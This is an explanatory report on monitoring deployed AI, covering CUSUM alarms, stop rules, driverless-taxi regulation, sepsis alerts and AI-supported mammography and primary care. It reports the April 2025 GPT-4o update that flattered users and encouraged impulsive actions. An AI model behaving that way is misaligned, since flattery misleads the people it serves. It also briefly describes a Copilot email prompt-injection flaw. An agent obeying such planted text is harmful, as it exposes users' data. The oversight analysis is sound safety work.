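S = max(0, previous S + μ − K − x).

Here μ is the normal average and K is an allowance for ordinary variation. Good days bring S back towards zero, while a persistent shortfall makes it grow. An alarm sounds when S exceeds a threshold H. Typical choices for detecting a fall of one standard deviation, σ, are K = 0.5σ and H = 4σ.

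Suppose X-ray software normally clears 86% of healthy patients, with a day-to-day standard deviation of 5 percentage points. The allowance K is then 2.5 and the alarm threshold H is 20, so a day on which the software clears x% of healthy patients adds 83.5 − x to the running total. In this example, performance starts to fall on day 4.

| Day | Healthy patients cleared | Added to total | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
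| 1 | 88% | −4.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 82% | +1.5 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 87% | −3.5 | 0 |
| 4 | 80% | +3.5 | 3.5 |
| 5 | 76% | +7.5 | 11.0 |
| 6 | 82% | +1.5 | 12.5 |
| 7 | 79% | +4.5 | 17.0 |
| 8 | 77% | +6.5 | 23.5: alarm |

No single day's result was remarkable, so an alarm set at three standard deviations below normal, or 71%, would never have gone off.

Raising H and K reduces false alarms but slows detection. Prathapan, Samala and colleagues measured this trade-off in *Quantifying input data drift in medical machine learning models by detecting change-points* by simulating a score that fell from 86% to 83%, with the same standard deviation of 5 points.

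| Threshold H | Allowance K | Average delay before detection | Average time between false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4σ | 0.6σ | 26.5 days | 404 days |
| 5σ | 0.6σ | 37 days | 1,251 days |
| 4σ | 1σ | 184 days | 8,197 days |
| 5σ | 1σ | 424 days | 62,519 days |

If a clinic sees 200 healthy patients a day, a fall of 3 points means six more unnecessary follow-ups daily. That adds up to about 160 before detection in the first row and 2,500 in the last. The first row's setting detects the fall sooner, but an operator who uses it to watch 50 separate measures will get a false alarm about once every eight days. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, has a tool for balancing false alarms against delay. As Prathapan describes it, the user enters an acceptable false-alarm rate, and the tool calculates the settings and the likely delay.

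A chart also needs an initial period in which the system is known to work normally. If the system is already faulty during that period, its later performance will be compared against a faulty baseline.

*On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (2025) uses another method, "testing by betting", which makes no assumption about how the data will change. The operator starts with an imaginary £1 and bets repeatedly that the system's error rate is above the permitted limit. If the rate is within the limit, the bets are at best fair, so the chance of ever reaching £20 is no more than 1 in 20, however often the operator checks.

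No method can quickly detect a change in how often something happens if reviewers rarely see it. To tell a doubled rate from an unchanged one, the operator needs a period in which about eight cases would normally turn up. In the chatbot example, that is one day for the filter and 800 days for random review, so the filter is the better source of alarms. But the filter's count can also rise because users have changed how they write, so the operator should check some of the new flags before treating the increase as real.

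### Records that omit the type of failure

Monitoring also depends on what the records contain. Salako and Muhammad used the conservative method from staged rollouts to calculate how far an assessor can be misled when a driverless car's log does not separate its safety monitor's false alarms from its missed dangers. The assessor starts 90% confident that the monitor meets a very strict target and wants to reach 95%.

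Not knowing the type makes no difference if no failure occurs, but it can matter enormously after a single failure. In one case, an assessor who knows the type needs about 10 trillion further decisions without a failure to regain 95% confidence. An assessor who does not know it needs only about a thousandth as many, even with the most pessimistic assumptions about the overall failure rate, and so becomes confident dangerously early.

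This happens because a good monitor might fail only by raising false alarms. If an assessor cannot rule that out, one missed danger is very strong evidence that the monitor is not good. Under the most pessimistic assumptions, no amount of later success restores confidence. An assessor who sees only "one failure", and not which kind, never considers this possibility.

When failures are unlabelled, Salako and Muhammad propose repeating the calculation for every possible combination of failure types and using the lowest confidence. For two failures, the combinations are two false alarms, two missed dangers, or one of each. The size of the gap comes from worst-case assumptions, and an assessor with more detailed prior evidence might find a smaller one. Recording the type still takes much less effort than observing trillions of extra decisions. A useful log also includes the software version,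 the driving conditions and the inputs, so that somebody can later work out the right decision.

### Reports that arrive late or never

Users do not report most of the harm they see. Dobi and colleagues found only a weak correlation between confirmed user reports and the measured rate of harmful posts, partly because people don't report material they were looking for. Reports can also rise without any increase in harm. If users report 5% of a chatbot's harmful answers and a more visible report button raises that share to 10%, the number of reports doubles.

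In medicine, it may take months to learn whether a system was right. Suppose the tumours missed by scan-reading software come to light at a steady rate over the two years after a scan. Three months after release, the average scan is six weeks old, so about 6% of the missed tumours will be known. Two confirmed misses would then suggest about 32 in total. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) points out that the correct answers are often delayed, costly or unavailable. A hospital can avoid some of the wait by having a second radiologist read a random sample of the scans that the software cleared.

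Privacy limits what anyone may read or keep. Pinterest's system samples posts rather than users, restricts access to the results and deletes them after a set time. Conversations about health or self-harm are harder to handle, because the text itself can identify someone. If an audit leaves out users who refuse consent, its results may not apply to them, and people in crisis may be more likely to refuse. Deleting records early also makes it impossible to trace a harm that appears a year later. One compromise is to delete most records quickly and keep a small random sample for longer, with names removed and access restricted.

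### Reviewers who stop noticing

People are bad at spotting things they rarely see. In a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner, volunteers searched images resembling luggage scans for tools. They missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1 in 100 did. Real cases may be far rarer than that in the chatbot conversations a reviewer reads. Frequent false alarms make the problem worse, and Singh warns that engineers start to ignore or disable the alarms.

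An operator can measure reviewers' attention by planting known failures. If 10 of every 1,000 conversations are planted, each reviewer sees a failure fairly often, which also helps keep them alert. After 30 days, a team that finds 240 of 300 planted cases has a catch rate of about 80%, and the operator should divide the number of real cases found by 0.8 to estimate the total. This works only if the planted cases are as hard to spot as real ones.

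AI reviewers don't get bored, but they still make mistakes. At Pinterest, a language model labels posts and people check a random sample of its labels. When the measured rate changes suddenly, the model relabels the same posts, and experts examine the ones that affected the result most before anyone accepts the change as real.

### Deciding when to stop

Many institutions use AI without a sustainable way to monitor it, according to *Digital infrastructures and data interoperability in radiology for prevention*, which recommends named owners and "stop rules". For X-ray software, such rules might look like this:

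| Trigger | Action | Who acts |
|---|---|---|
| The software contributes to a death or serious injury | Stop using it | Any senior clinician on duty |
| The cumulative-sum chart gives an alarm | Return to the previous version and investigate | Automatic |
| Inputs drift, but accuracy appears stable | Retest on 500 recent scans within a week | Monitoring team |
| Records stop arriving for an hour | Have radiologists read every scan | Automatic |

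The last trigger matters because a broken monitor and a perfect system both produce no alarms. The person on duty should be able to stop the system without asking anyone whose pay depends on keeping it running. Restarting it should need a second person's approval.

The triggers should reflect harm as well as statistical significance. With a million cases before and after an update, a fall in accuracy from 90% to 89.9% would be statistically significant. *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* warns that such a change may not matter to patients.

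Stopping can also do harm. Suppose an alarm takes two days to investigate. If the fault is real, the software will miss four extra tumours in that time, but going back to manual reading would delay one serious diagnosis. If a miss and a delay are equally bad, the hospital should stop when the chance that the fault is real exceeds 25%. Returning to an older version that worked well usually does less harm than having no software, so the hospital can switch to it when the chance of a real fault is lower.

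Software companies often reduce the risk of an update with a small trial release, called a "canary". For example, 1% of users get the new version, and a program restores the old one if complaints exceed a set limit. With 10,000 trial conversations a day and a normal complaint rate of 0.5%, the company would expect about 50 complaints a day. Chance alone would almost never produce 80 complaints, so a limit of 80 would quickly reveal a doubling of the complaint rate with few false alarms. But a harm that affects 1 conversation in 100,000 would occur in the trial only once every ten days on average.

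A trial can also measure the wrong thing. In April 2025, an OpenAI update made GPT-4o, the model then used in ChatGPT, excessively flattering. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update also validated users' doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. Some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, but the company had no test for flattery in its release process, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. People tend to like flattery, so their approval was a poor test for this fault.

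OpenAI began releasing the update to all users on a Thursday and finished on the Friday. By Sunday the problem was clear, and the company changed the model's instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the old version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI reversed the update quickly, but had expanded it from a small test to all users in about a day. The company has since said it will block a release over concerns about behaviour even when its metrics look good.

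### What a rollback cannot undo

Restoring an old version changes only what the system does next. It does not undo earlier harm, such as a pedestrian's injury, a leak of private data, or the disclosure of dangerous instructions. A patient whose tumour the software missed remains undiagnosed until somebody rereads the scan, so withdrawing medical software should include a search for people it may have harmed.

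AI agents add to the list because they can send messages, delete files or move money. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, since repaired, that could have let a specially written email expose sensitive data without the user clicking on anything. It notes that such attacks can make an agent take irreversible actions. These actions have to be checked before they take effect. An operator can require a person to approve large payments, keep deleted files for 30 days, or hold outgoing messages for a few minutes to give a monitor time to block them.

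## What has the gradual expansion of driverless taxis shown?

California has one of the best-documented staged rollouts of a high-risk AI system. Two companies, Waymo and Cruise, worked through the same permits there, from test cars with a driver to paid rides without one. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, now carries passengers in 15 US metropolitan areas. Cruise, which General Motors controlled, lost its California permits in October 2023 and never resumed driverless rides.

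### California's permits

Two state agencies share control of driverless taxis. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether a car may drive itself on public roads, and the Public Utilities Commission decides whether a company may carry passengers and charge them.

| Step | Agency | What the company may do | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing with a driver | DMV | Test on public roads | A trained driver ready to take over, $5 million of insurance, crash reports |
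| Driverless testing | DMV | Test with nobody at the wheel | A remote link to the car, a plan for police and firefighters, notice to local authorities |
| Deployment | DMV | Offer the cars for public use | Stated operating conditions, such as roads, speeds and weather |
| Pilot service | Commission | Carry passengers free of charge | A DMV permit and regular trip reports |
| Paid service | Commission | Charge fares | The same, and a passenger safety plan if there is no driver |

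Waymo received the first driverless testing permit in October 2018, and Cruise received its own two years later. In June 2022, Cruise became the first company to charge for driverless rides in San Francisco. It was allowed to use up to 30 cars, between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m., at no more than 30 miles per hour, and not in heavy rain or fog. On 10 August 2023, the Commission let both companies charge for driverless rides throughout the city, day and night. The fire department had objected because the cars kept getting in its crews' way.

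These steps limited early exposure, but California did not require companies to meet a set crash rate before expanding. A week after the vote, a Cruise taxi collided with a fire engine, and Cruise agreed to the DMV's request to halve its fleet.

### The suspension of Cruise

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise taxi. The taxi braked, hit her and stopped. Its software then wrongly classified the collision as a side impact, and the taxi pulled over, as it normally did after a minor collision, dragging the woman about 20 feet underneath it. She survived with serious injuries.

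The DMV said that at a meeting the next day, Cruise showed officials a video that ended when the car first stopped. Cruise said it had played the whole recording. A law firm hired by Cruise later concluded that staff had tried to play it all, but that a bad internet connection had probably kept officials from seeing the whole video, and that nobody from Cruise had mentioned the dragging. The DMV received the full video on 13 October and suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, saying that the cars were unsafe and that the company had misrepresented their safety. Two days later, Cruise stopped running its driverless cars in other states. In 2024, Cruise admitted giving federal regulators a false report, and General Motors stopped funding Cruise's taxi business.

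The DMV could halt the whole fleet in a day, but took three weeks to do so, partly because the company held the evidence. That power would have been much more useful if the permit had required the company to give the DMV the complete recording of any injury crash within 24 hours.

### Waymo's crash record

Waymo kept expanding, adding Los Angeles in 2024 and getting final approval in August 2026 to start in San Diego (Aere, 2026, *Like it or not, Waymo is ready to fully launch*). By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in the five areas for which Waymo publishes comparisons. The table gives its crash rates in those areas and the number of crashes those rates imply.

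| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Waymo crashes | Crashes expected of human drivers | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 3 | 58 | 95% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 183 | 1,024 | 82% |
| Airbag inflates in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 80 | 437 | 82% |

Chance cannot explain the difference in the first row. At 95% confidence, a fleet that has three such crashes could have a true average of up to 7.8 over that distance, which is still 87% below 58. If the comparison is misleading, the cause must be the benchmark or the way Waymo counts its own crashes. Waymo counts a serious injury only when a police report confirms it, and lists a case as "unknown" if it cannot get the report in time. If seven such cases proved serious, the reduction would fall to 83%.

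### How Waymo calculates the benchmark

The benchmark starts with police crash records and mileage estimates for passenger vehicles in the counties where Waymo operates. It leaves out freeways, where Waymo has driven too little for a comparison.

Waymo counts the vehicles involved in crashes rather than the crashes themselves. If two people each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed once in 100. A Waymo that drives 100 miles and hits another car has the same crash rate as each of those drivers. Comparing it with the rate of one crash in 200 miles would make it look twice as dangerous as they are.

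The next adjustment is for location. Suppose human drivers have 6 injury crashes per million miles in a city's centre and 2 in its suburbs, and do 20% of their driving in the centre. Their average is 2.8. Taxis that do 70% of their driving in the centre should be compared with a human rate of 0.7 × 6 + 0.3 × 2, or 4.8. A taxi fleet with a rate of 3 would have more injury crashes per mile than the city's average driver, but 38% fewer than people driving on the same streets.

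This adjustment makes sense, but the combined result depends heavily on San Francisco, which accounts for more than half of the 1,024 expected crashes. The benchmark for injury crashes is 6.71 per million miles there and 2.49 in Los Angeles. Waymo's reduction is 90% in San Francisco, 65% in Los Angeles and about 73% across the four areas outside San Francisco.

Waymo also allows for crashes that people never report to the police, which US government researchers estimate at 32% of injury crashes. It divides the police figure by 0.68, which raises it by nearly half. The 32% is a national estimate and may differ between cities. Without the correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be 74% instead of 82%. Waymo does not apply the correction to its results for serious injuries or airbag deployments.

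The gains also vary with the type of crash:

| Crashes with any injury | Expected of human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| One vehicle runs into the back of another | 169 | 88 | 48% |

Front-to-rear crashes make up 17% of the total for human drivers but 48% of Waymo's. The published totals do not separate crashes in which a Waymo hit the car in front from those in which another driver hit the Waymo from behind. A car can do little about an inattentive driver behind it, but it may also cause such crashes by braking unexpectedly.

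### Objections to the comparison

Most of this evidence comes from Waymo. Journals have reviewed the method, and outsiders can repeat the calculation because companies must report these crashes to the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). The insurer Swiss Re studied liability claims from 25 million miles of driving and found 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than with human drivers. Claims are a useful check because they do not depend on police reports, but Swiss Re did the study with Waymo.

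Missy Cummings, an engineer at George Mason University, reached a much less favourable result from early California data, finding that Waymo and Cruise cars had more non-fatal crashes per mile than human drivers. Waymo's general response to such comparisons is that it must report any contact that causes damage, while about 60% of human drivers' property-damage crashes are never reported. Excluding collisions with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, 41% of Waymo's reported collisions changed neither vehicle's speed by as much as 1 mile per hour. This is a good reason to compare injuries instead of all crashes.

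Other critics object that the benchmark includes drunk and distracted drivers and old cars, when the public might reasonably expect a driverless taxi to match a sober person in a new car. Waymo replies that it measures its effect on roads as they are, and that nobody records how many miles people drive while sober. The Swiss Re study still found 86% fewer property claims and 90% fewer injury claims for Waymo than for cars from model years 2018 to 2021. Even if excluding drunk and distracted drivers halved the benchmark, it would be 29 serious-injury crashes, compared with Waymo's three.

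Waymo's cars also drive empty part of the time, so there are fewer people in them to hurt. Waymo points out that airbags inflate whether or not anyone is inside, and that crashes that set off an airbag fell by about as much as injury crashes did.

The most important objection for future safety is that the total of 271.3 million miles combines many versions of the software. It reflects the fleet's past performance and cannot show that the latest release is safe. Waymo says that dividing the miles by version would leave too few for each, which is a fair statistical point, and that it relies on a separate safety case to approve each release.

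### What the mileage says about deaths

Waymo says it has not driven far enough for a statistically significant comparison of fatal crashes, so it does not publish one. RAND's minimum of 275 million miles applies only if there are no deaths, and people have died in crashes involving Waymo cars. In San Francisco in January 2025, a speeding driver hit a line of stopped cars that included an empty Waymo, and one person died. In Tempe, Arizona, that September, a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo and another driver then hit him. In Dallas in August 2026, a car struck a man and threw him against a Waymo in the opposite lane, as CBS News reported in *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026).

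Another road user seems to have started each of these crashes. The crashes still belong in the comparison because the human benchmark also includes drivers who were not at fault. Two of the three happened in the areas and period that Waymo's figures cover. If those were the only two, the true rate could be as high as 2.3 deaths per 100 million miles at 95% confidence, about twice the national rate that RAND used.

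The large fall in serious injuries is a reason to expect fewer deaths. Waymo also tested its software in simulated reconstructions of fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. But these simulations cover only crashes that human drivers have had, so they could not reveal a danger like the one in the Cruise crash.

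### The school buses

American drivers must stop for a school bus when its red lights are flashing and its stop sign is out, because children may be crossing. In August 2025 Waymo released software with a new way of predicting what other road users intended to do. Its cars already had a feature that kept them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. With the new predictions, a car that had correctly stopped for a school bus could determine that it was blocking the bus and drive on. Waymo explains this in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which dates the first known case to 22 September.

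On the same day, a Waymo in Atlanta stopped for a school bus and then drove around it while children were getting off. A media report of the incident led NHTSA to open an investigation on 17 October. Because Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week, NHTSA concluded in *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) that similar incidents had probably happened before.

Waymo found the fault in October and installed a fix in every affected car between 5 and 17 November. Its cars continued to pass school buses illegally in Austin, Texas. In a memo of 20 November, the school district counted five violations since a letter from Waymo dated 5 November, although some of those cars may not yet have had the new software. School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* reports that the district demanded that Waymo stop driving while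 children travel to and from school, and that Waymo disagreed. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Waymo believed its cars now did better than human drivers in this situation.

On 10 December Waymo filed a recall of 3,067 vehicles. Every car already had the fix, so the recall only put the fault on record. The filing linked the fault to 12 traffic citations and no collisions.

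On 12 January 2026 another Waymo passed a school bus in Austin, and this time the immediate cause was a remote assistant's error. The car stopped and sent the assistant, who was in Michigan, the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered no, and the car drove on while the bus was still picking up children. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the federal accident investigators, notes that five other vehicles passed the same bus. The recall had corrected a different cause of the same mistake.

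NHTSA opened recall query RQ26006 on 6 November 2026 to assess whether the fix was adequate. The query covers 2,895 vehicles, which *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo* (St-Pierre, 2026) puts at about three quarters of Waymo's fleet. Most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after 17 November 2025, the date on which Waymo said the fix was complete. *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (Claims Journal, 2026) gives 19 violations in Austin and six in Atlanta, but School Transportation News had reported 24 in Austin by mid-January. NHTSA keeps its own total confidential, according to *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (Bot Mutiny, 2026).

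Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March. The lack of citations is encouraging but weak evidence, because schools close for much of the summer and a citation requires a camera or a witness and an authority that issues tickets. NHTSA has not yet announced whether the fix failed.

### Why the average missed it

None of the school-bus incidents that Waymo linked to the fault caused a collision, so they did not affect the crash rates. Even a real danger to children might barely change those rates. If a fleet had 100 injury crashes a year and illegally passed a school bus 100 times a year, and 1 in 500 of those passes injured a child, the passes would add an average of 0.2 injury crashes a year, or 0.2%. The fleet could remain more than 80% safer than human drivers while illegally passing a school bus about twice a week.

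The right measure is the failure probability per demand, where each encounter with a stopped school bus is a demand. Nobody has published the number of encounters. 25 violations would mean a failure rate of 1 in 40 if there were 1,000 encounters, or 1 in 2,000 if there were 50,000. Waymo could publish this rate, and a regulator could set a limit for it before the next school year.

Given what happened in Austin, people may well pass school buses illegally more often than Waymo's cars do. But a software fault can repeat in thousands of cars until somebody corrects it, whereas a human violation is one person's decision. Waymo could also have kept its cars away from schools for a few hours a day. That would have cost it only some fares, so refusing would have been hard to justify under a rule such as "as low as reasonably practicable".

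### Closing the freeways

The school district could only ask, because Texas does not let local authorities regulate driverless cars. California's DMV could do more when a different fault kept recurring. Waymo tested on the state's freeways for years before offering public rides there in November 2025 (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). In May 2026, its cars drove into active construction zones. Waymo paused freeway rides, recalled nearly 4,000 vehicles, changed the software and resumed service about two months later (Talk 650 KSTE, 2026, *Waymo Resumes Freeway Operations After Software Fix*).

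On 5 November three Waymos entered a closed section of Route 101 near Burlingame, where workers might have been present. The next day another Waymo tried to pass highway patrol cars that were deliberately slowing traffic. The DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from all California freeways from 11 November, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo replied that the Route 101 incident had caused no injuries or collisions. According to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, the company then suspended freeway rides in its other markets. Waymo's crash statistics compare only driving on surface streets, so it could not use them to answer the DMV's concern.

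The DMV acted within a week and before anyone was hurt, whereas the Cruise suspension followed a serious injury. It also barred Waymo only from the roads where the fault was dangerous, so the company's other rides continued. A limited restriction is easier for a regulator to use early because, if it proves mistaken, it does far less damage than closing the whole service.

KQED's *'Hazard to Public Safety'* (2026) reports that the restriction will stay until Waymo shows that its cars reliably detect construction zones, emergency vehicles and similar hazards, and the DMV has given no date for lifting it. The test needs to be large. If the fleet meets 50 freeway closures a day, 300 trials without a failure would still be consistent with an intrusion every two days, by the zero-failure bound. Showing that intrusions happen at most once a year would take about 55,000 such trials, which is practical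 only in a simulator.

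## How is AI introduced into patient care before its effects are known?

A hospital may wait years to find out whether an AI tool helped its patients, because a cancer that the tool missed can take that long to cause symptoms. Hospitals therefore introduce AI on partial evidence and ideally add to that evidence in stages. In the United States, many hospitals adopted an alarm for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, before outsiders had tested it properly.

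### A sepsis alarm in hundreds of hospitals

Epic Systems sells record-keeping software to more than half of US hospitals and health systems. In 2018 it released a model that recalculated each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Researchers at the University of Michigan then compared the model's scores with what happened in 38,455 hospital stays, 2,552 of which involved sepsis. They published the results in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021).

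Their main measure was the *area under the curve* (AUC), which is the chance that the model gives a random patient with sepsis a higher score than a random patient without it. Random guessing would score 0.5. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, but the Michigan researchers found 0.63. The model raised an alert in 6,971 stays, and only 843 of those patients, about one in eight, had sepsis. It missed another 1,709 sepsis cases. Doctors had given timely antibiotics to most of the 843, so only 183 alerts, or 1 in 38, identified a patient whose treatment was late.

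Much of the gap came from how each side defined success. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, such as by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a clinical definition and ignored scores that came after a clinician had acted. An alert that comes after the clinician has spotted the problem may be accurate, but it does not help the patient. Epic disputed the study, as Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. Tests elsewhere gave AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, so one hospital's result was a poor guide to another's.

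Epic released a second version in 2022, which each hospital can adjust using its own records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems. Its AUC was 0.82 to 0.92, and it outperformed the old version at every site. But at the threshold that caught 60% of sepsis cases, 74% to 87% of alerts were false alarms. That threshold ranged from a score of 14 at one site to 37 at another, so a hospital that copied another's setting could miss many cases or overwhelm its staff with alerts.

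Even the 60% figure excludes patients who developed sepsis in their first hour, before a blood count was available, because the model's scores were not considered reliable that early. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan, so the model caught about 42% of the total. In August 2025, more than 100 health care organisations were still using the original version.

### The question each stage answers

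Software that reads mammograms, the X-rays used to look for breast cancer, shows what a more gradual introduction can involve.

| Stage | Question it answers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Past records | Would the software have recognised known cases? | Score old mammograms of women whose later diagnoses are on file |
| Another hospital's records | Does it work on other patients and equipment? | Repeat the test in another country |
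| Silent trial | Does it run reliably on today's patients, and how often would it raise an alarm? | Score new mammograms without showing anyone the scores |
| Supervised use | What do clinicians do with its advice? | Let it flag cases that two radiologists have passed as normal |
| Controlled trial | Are patients better off with it? | Assign women at random to screening with or without it |
| Surveillance after approval | Does it still work after updates and changes in the patients? | Count missed cancers every year |

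Transpara, made by the Dutch company ScreenPoint Medical, has been through several of these stages. It scores each mammogram from 1 to 10, with about a tenth of mammograms at each score. In an early study of past records, *Can artificial intelligence reduce the interval cancer rate in mammography screening?*, Lång, Hofvind and colleagues (2021) ran software with the same scale on the earlier mammograms of 429 Swedish women whose cancers had appeared between screenings. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* reports that, on Norwegian records, version 1.7 gave the top score to 87% of the cancers that screening had found and 45% of those that appeared later.

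These tests show whether the software can recognise a cancer, but not whether a radiologist will act on its score. A silent trial cannot show that either, and it leaves some outcomes unknown because nobody performs a biopsy to check for cancer when the software flags a woman whom the radiologists clear.

In supervised use, clinicians see the software's advice, but its influence on care is limited. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes an earlier study in which two radiologists read every mammogram as usual, and a high AI score sent a case to a group discussion even if neither radiologist had found it suspicious. This can cause unnecessary follow-ups, but it is unlikely to make radiologists miss more cancers. It also doesn't save them work, and saving work is one of the main reasons to want the software.

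### The Swedish breast-screening trial

The MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), in southwest Sweden, tested whether AI could safely reduce radiologists' workload. Between April 2021 and December 2022, a computer randomly assigned 105,934 women to one of two groups after their mammograms had been taken. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram, the standard practice in Europe. In the other group, two radiologists read the mammograms that Transpara scored 10, and one radiologist read the rest, so the software could not clear a woman by itself. It also marked suspicious areas on mammograms with scores of 8 or more.

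*Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, 2023) reported a safety check on the first 80,000 women. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) gave the final results.

| | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| **Safety check, 2022** | | |
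| Women | 39,996 | 40,024 |
| Cancers found at screening | 244 | 203 |
| Women called back for more tests | 861 | 817 |
| Readings by radiologists | 46,345 | 83,231 |
| **Final results, 2026** | | |
| Cancers that appeared between screenings | 82 | 93 |
| Share of all cancers that screening found | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The software cut radiologists' readings by 44% because it directed them to the mammograms most likely to show cancer. At the safety check, the 7% of mammograms with a score of 10 contained 85% of the cancers found in the AI group.

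The researchers had decided in advance that they could halt the trial if the AI group's detection rate was as low as 3 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with the usual 5. They extracted the data on 12 September 2022 and a week later had a preliminary rate of 6.1 per 1,000, so the trial continued.

The limit was clear, but the researchers checked it late. If the rate had been 3 per 1,000, screening would have missed about 80 extra cancers among the 40,000 women in the AI group by then. An earlier check, after the first 10,000 women in that group, could have helped. The usual rate would produce about 50 cancers among them. A rule to pause at 37 or fewer would have caught a fall to 3 per 1,000 about 91% of the time, after about 20 extra missed cancers. The chance of pausing needlessly would have been 3%. The researchers did monitor how often radiologists called women back, since a drop could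 have been an early sign of missed cancers.

### Why the final answer took until 2026

Some cancers found at screening would never have harmed the woman, and treating them does harm without any gain, so finding more cancers is not necessarily a benefit. The trial's main outcome was therefore *interval cancers*, which appear between a normal result and the next screening and tend to be more aggressive. If a new method finds dangerous cancers earlier, fewer should appear in that interval.

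This outcome is slow to measure because Swedish women are usually screened every 18 months to two years, and the last participants joined in December 2022. It is also rare, affecting fewer than 2 women in 1,000, so the trial needed about 100,000 participants. The results appeared in January 2026.

The AI group had 12% fewer interval cancers, but chance could explain the difference. The 95% confidence interval ran from 35% fewer to 18% more. The trial was designed to rule out an increase of more than 20%, and it narrowly did so. It is good evidence that AI-supported reading did not make screening much worse, and weaker evidence that it reduced interval cancers.

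The share of cancers found was 73.8% without AI and 80.5% with it, a statistically significant increase, but most of the increase comes from extra cancers found at screening. The percentages imply that screening found about 338 cancers with AI and 262 without. If the AI group had had 93 interval cancers, as the other group did, its share would still have been 338 ÷ 431, or 78%. Screening with AI found about 76 more cancers, but there were only 11 fewer interval cancers. The other extra cancers may be ones that the next screening would have found anyway, or ones that would never have caused harm, and later screening rounds are needed to tell these apart.

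The 2023 paper suggested that health services could consider using the method to relieve a shortage of radiologists. Many Swedish regions had started to introduce AI-supported screening before the final results came out, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*. That was a reasonable risk where a radiologist still read every mammogram and the region could go back to double reading. It was less reasonable for hospitals with different scanners or less experienced staff, because MASAI used one make of machine and one reading centre, where nearly all the radiologists had years of experience.

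### A second opinion in Nairobi

Penda Health runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Most patients there see clinical officers, who train for three years and then spend a year as supervised interns. Penda's tool, AI Consult, uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to read a clinician's notes during a visit. It shows a green tick if it finds no problem, a yellow bell for a moderate concern and a red pop-up for a serious one, but the clinician makes every decision.

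*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes how Penda introduced its AI tool. In an early version from February 2024, clinicians had to ask for advice. Penda's staff reviewed 100 random cases and found no harmful advice in the 99 they could assess. By the zero-failure bound, this result is consistent with harmful advice in up to 3% of cases, so the review justified a larger trial with monitoring but not a claim that harm was rare.

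The next version ran automatically. From 30 January to 18 April 2025, Penda gave it to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics. For the other half, it ran without showing its warnings. At first, about 35% to 40% of visits in both groups ended with a red warning unresolved, so clinicians who could see the warnings were hardly acting on them. Penda made the software faster, coached its staff and showed clinicians how they compared with their colleagues. The share then fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at about 40% among the others.

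To measure errors, 108 doctors rated the notes from 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. After the first month, they found these reductions:

| Type of error | Reduction with AI Consult | Visits per error avoided |
|---|---|---|
| Taking the patient's history | 32% | 11 |
| Choosing tests | 10% | 28 |
| Diagnosis | 16% | 18 |
| Treatment | 13% | 14 |

During the first month, before the coaching, treatment errors fell by only 4%, which could have been due to chance. The benefit depended on both the software and how the clinics used it.

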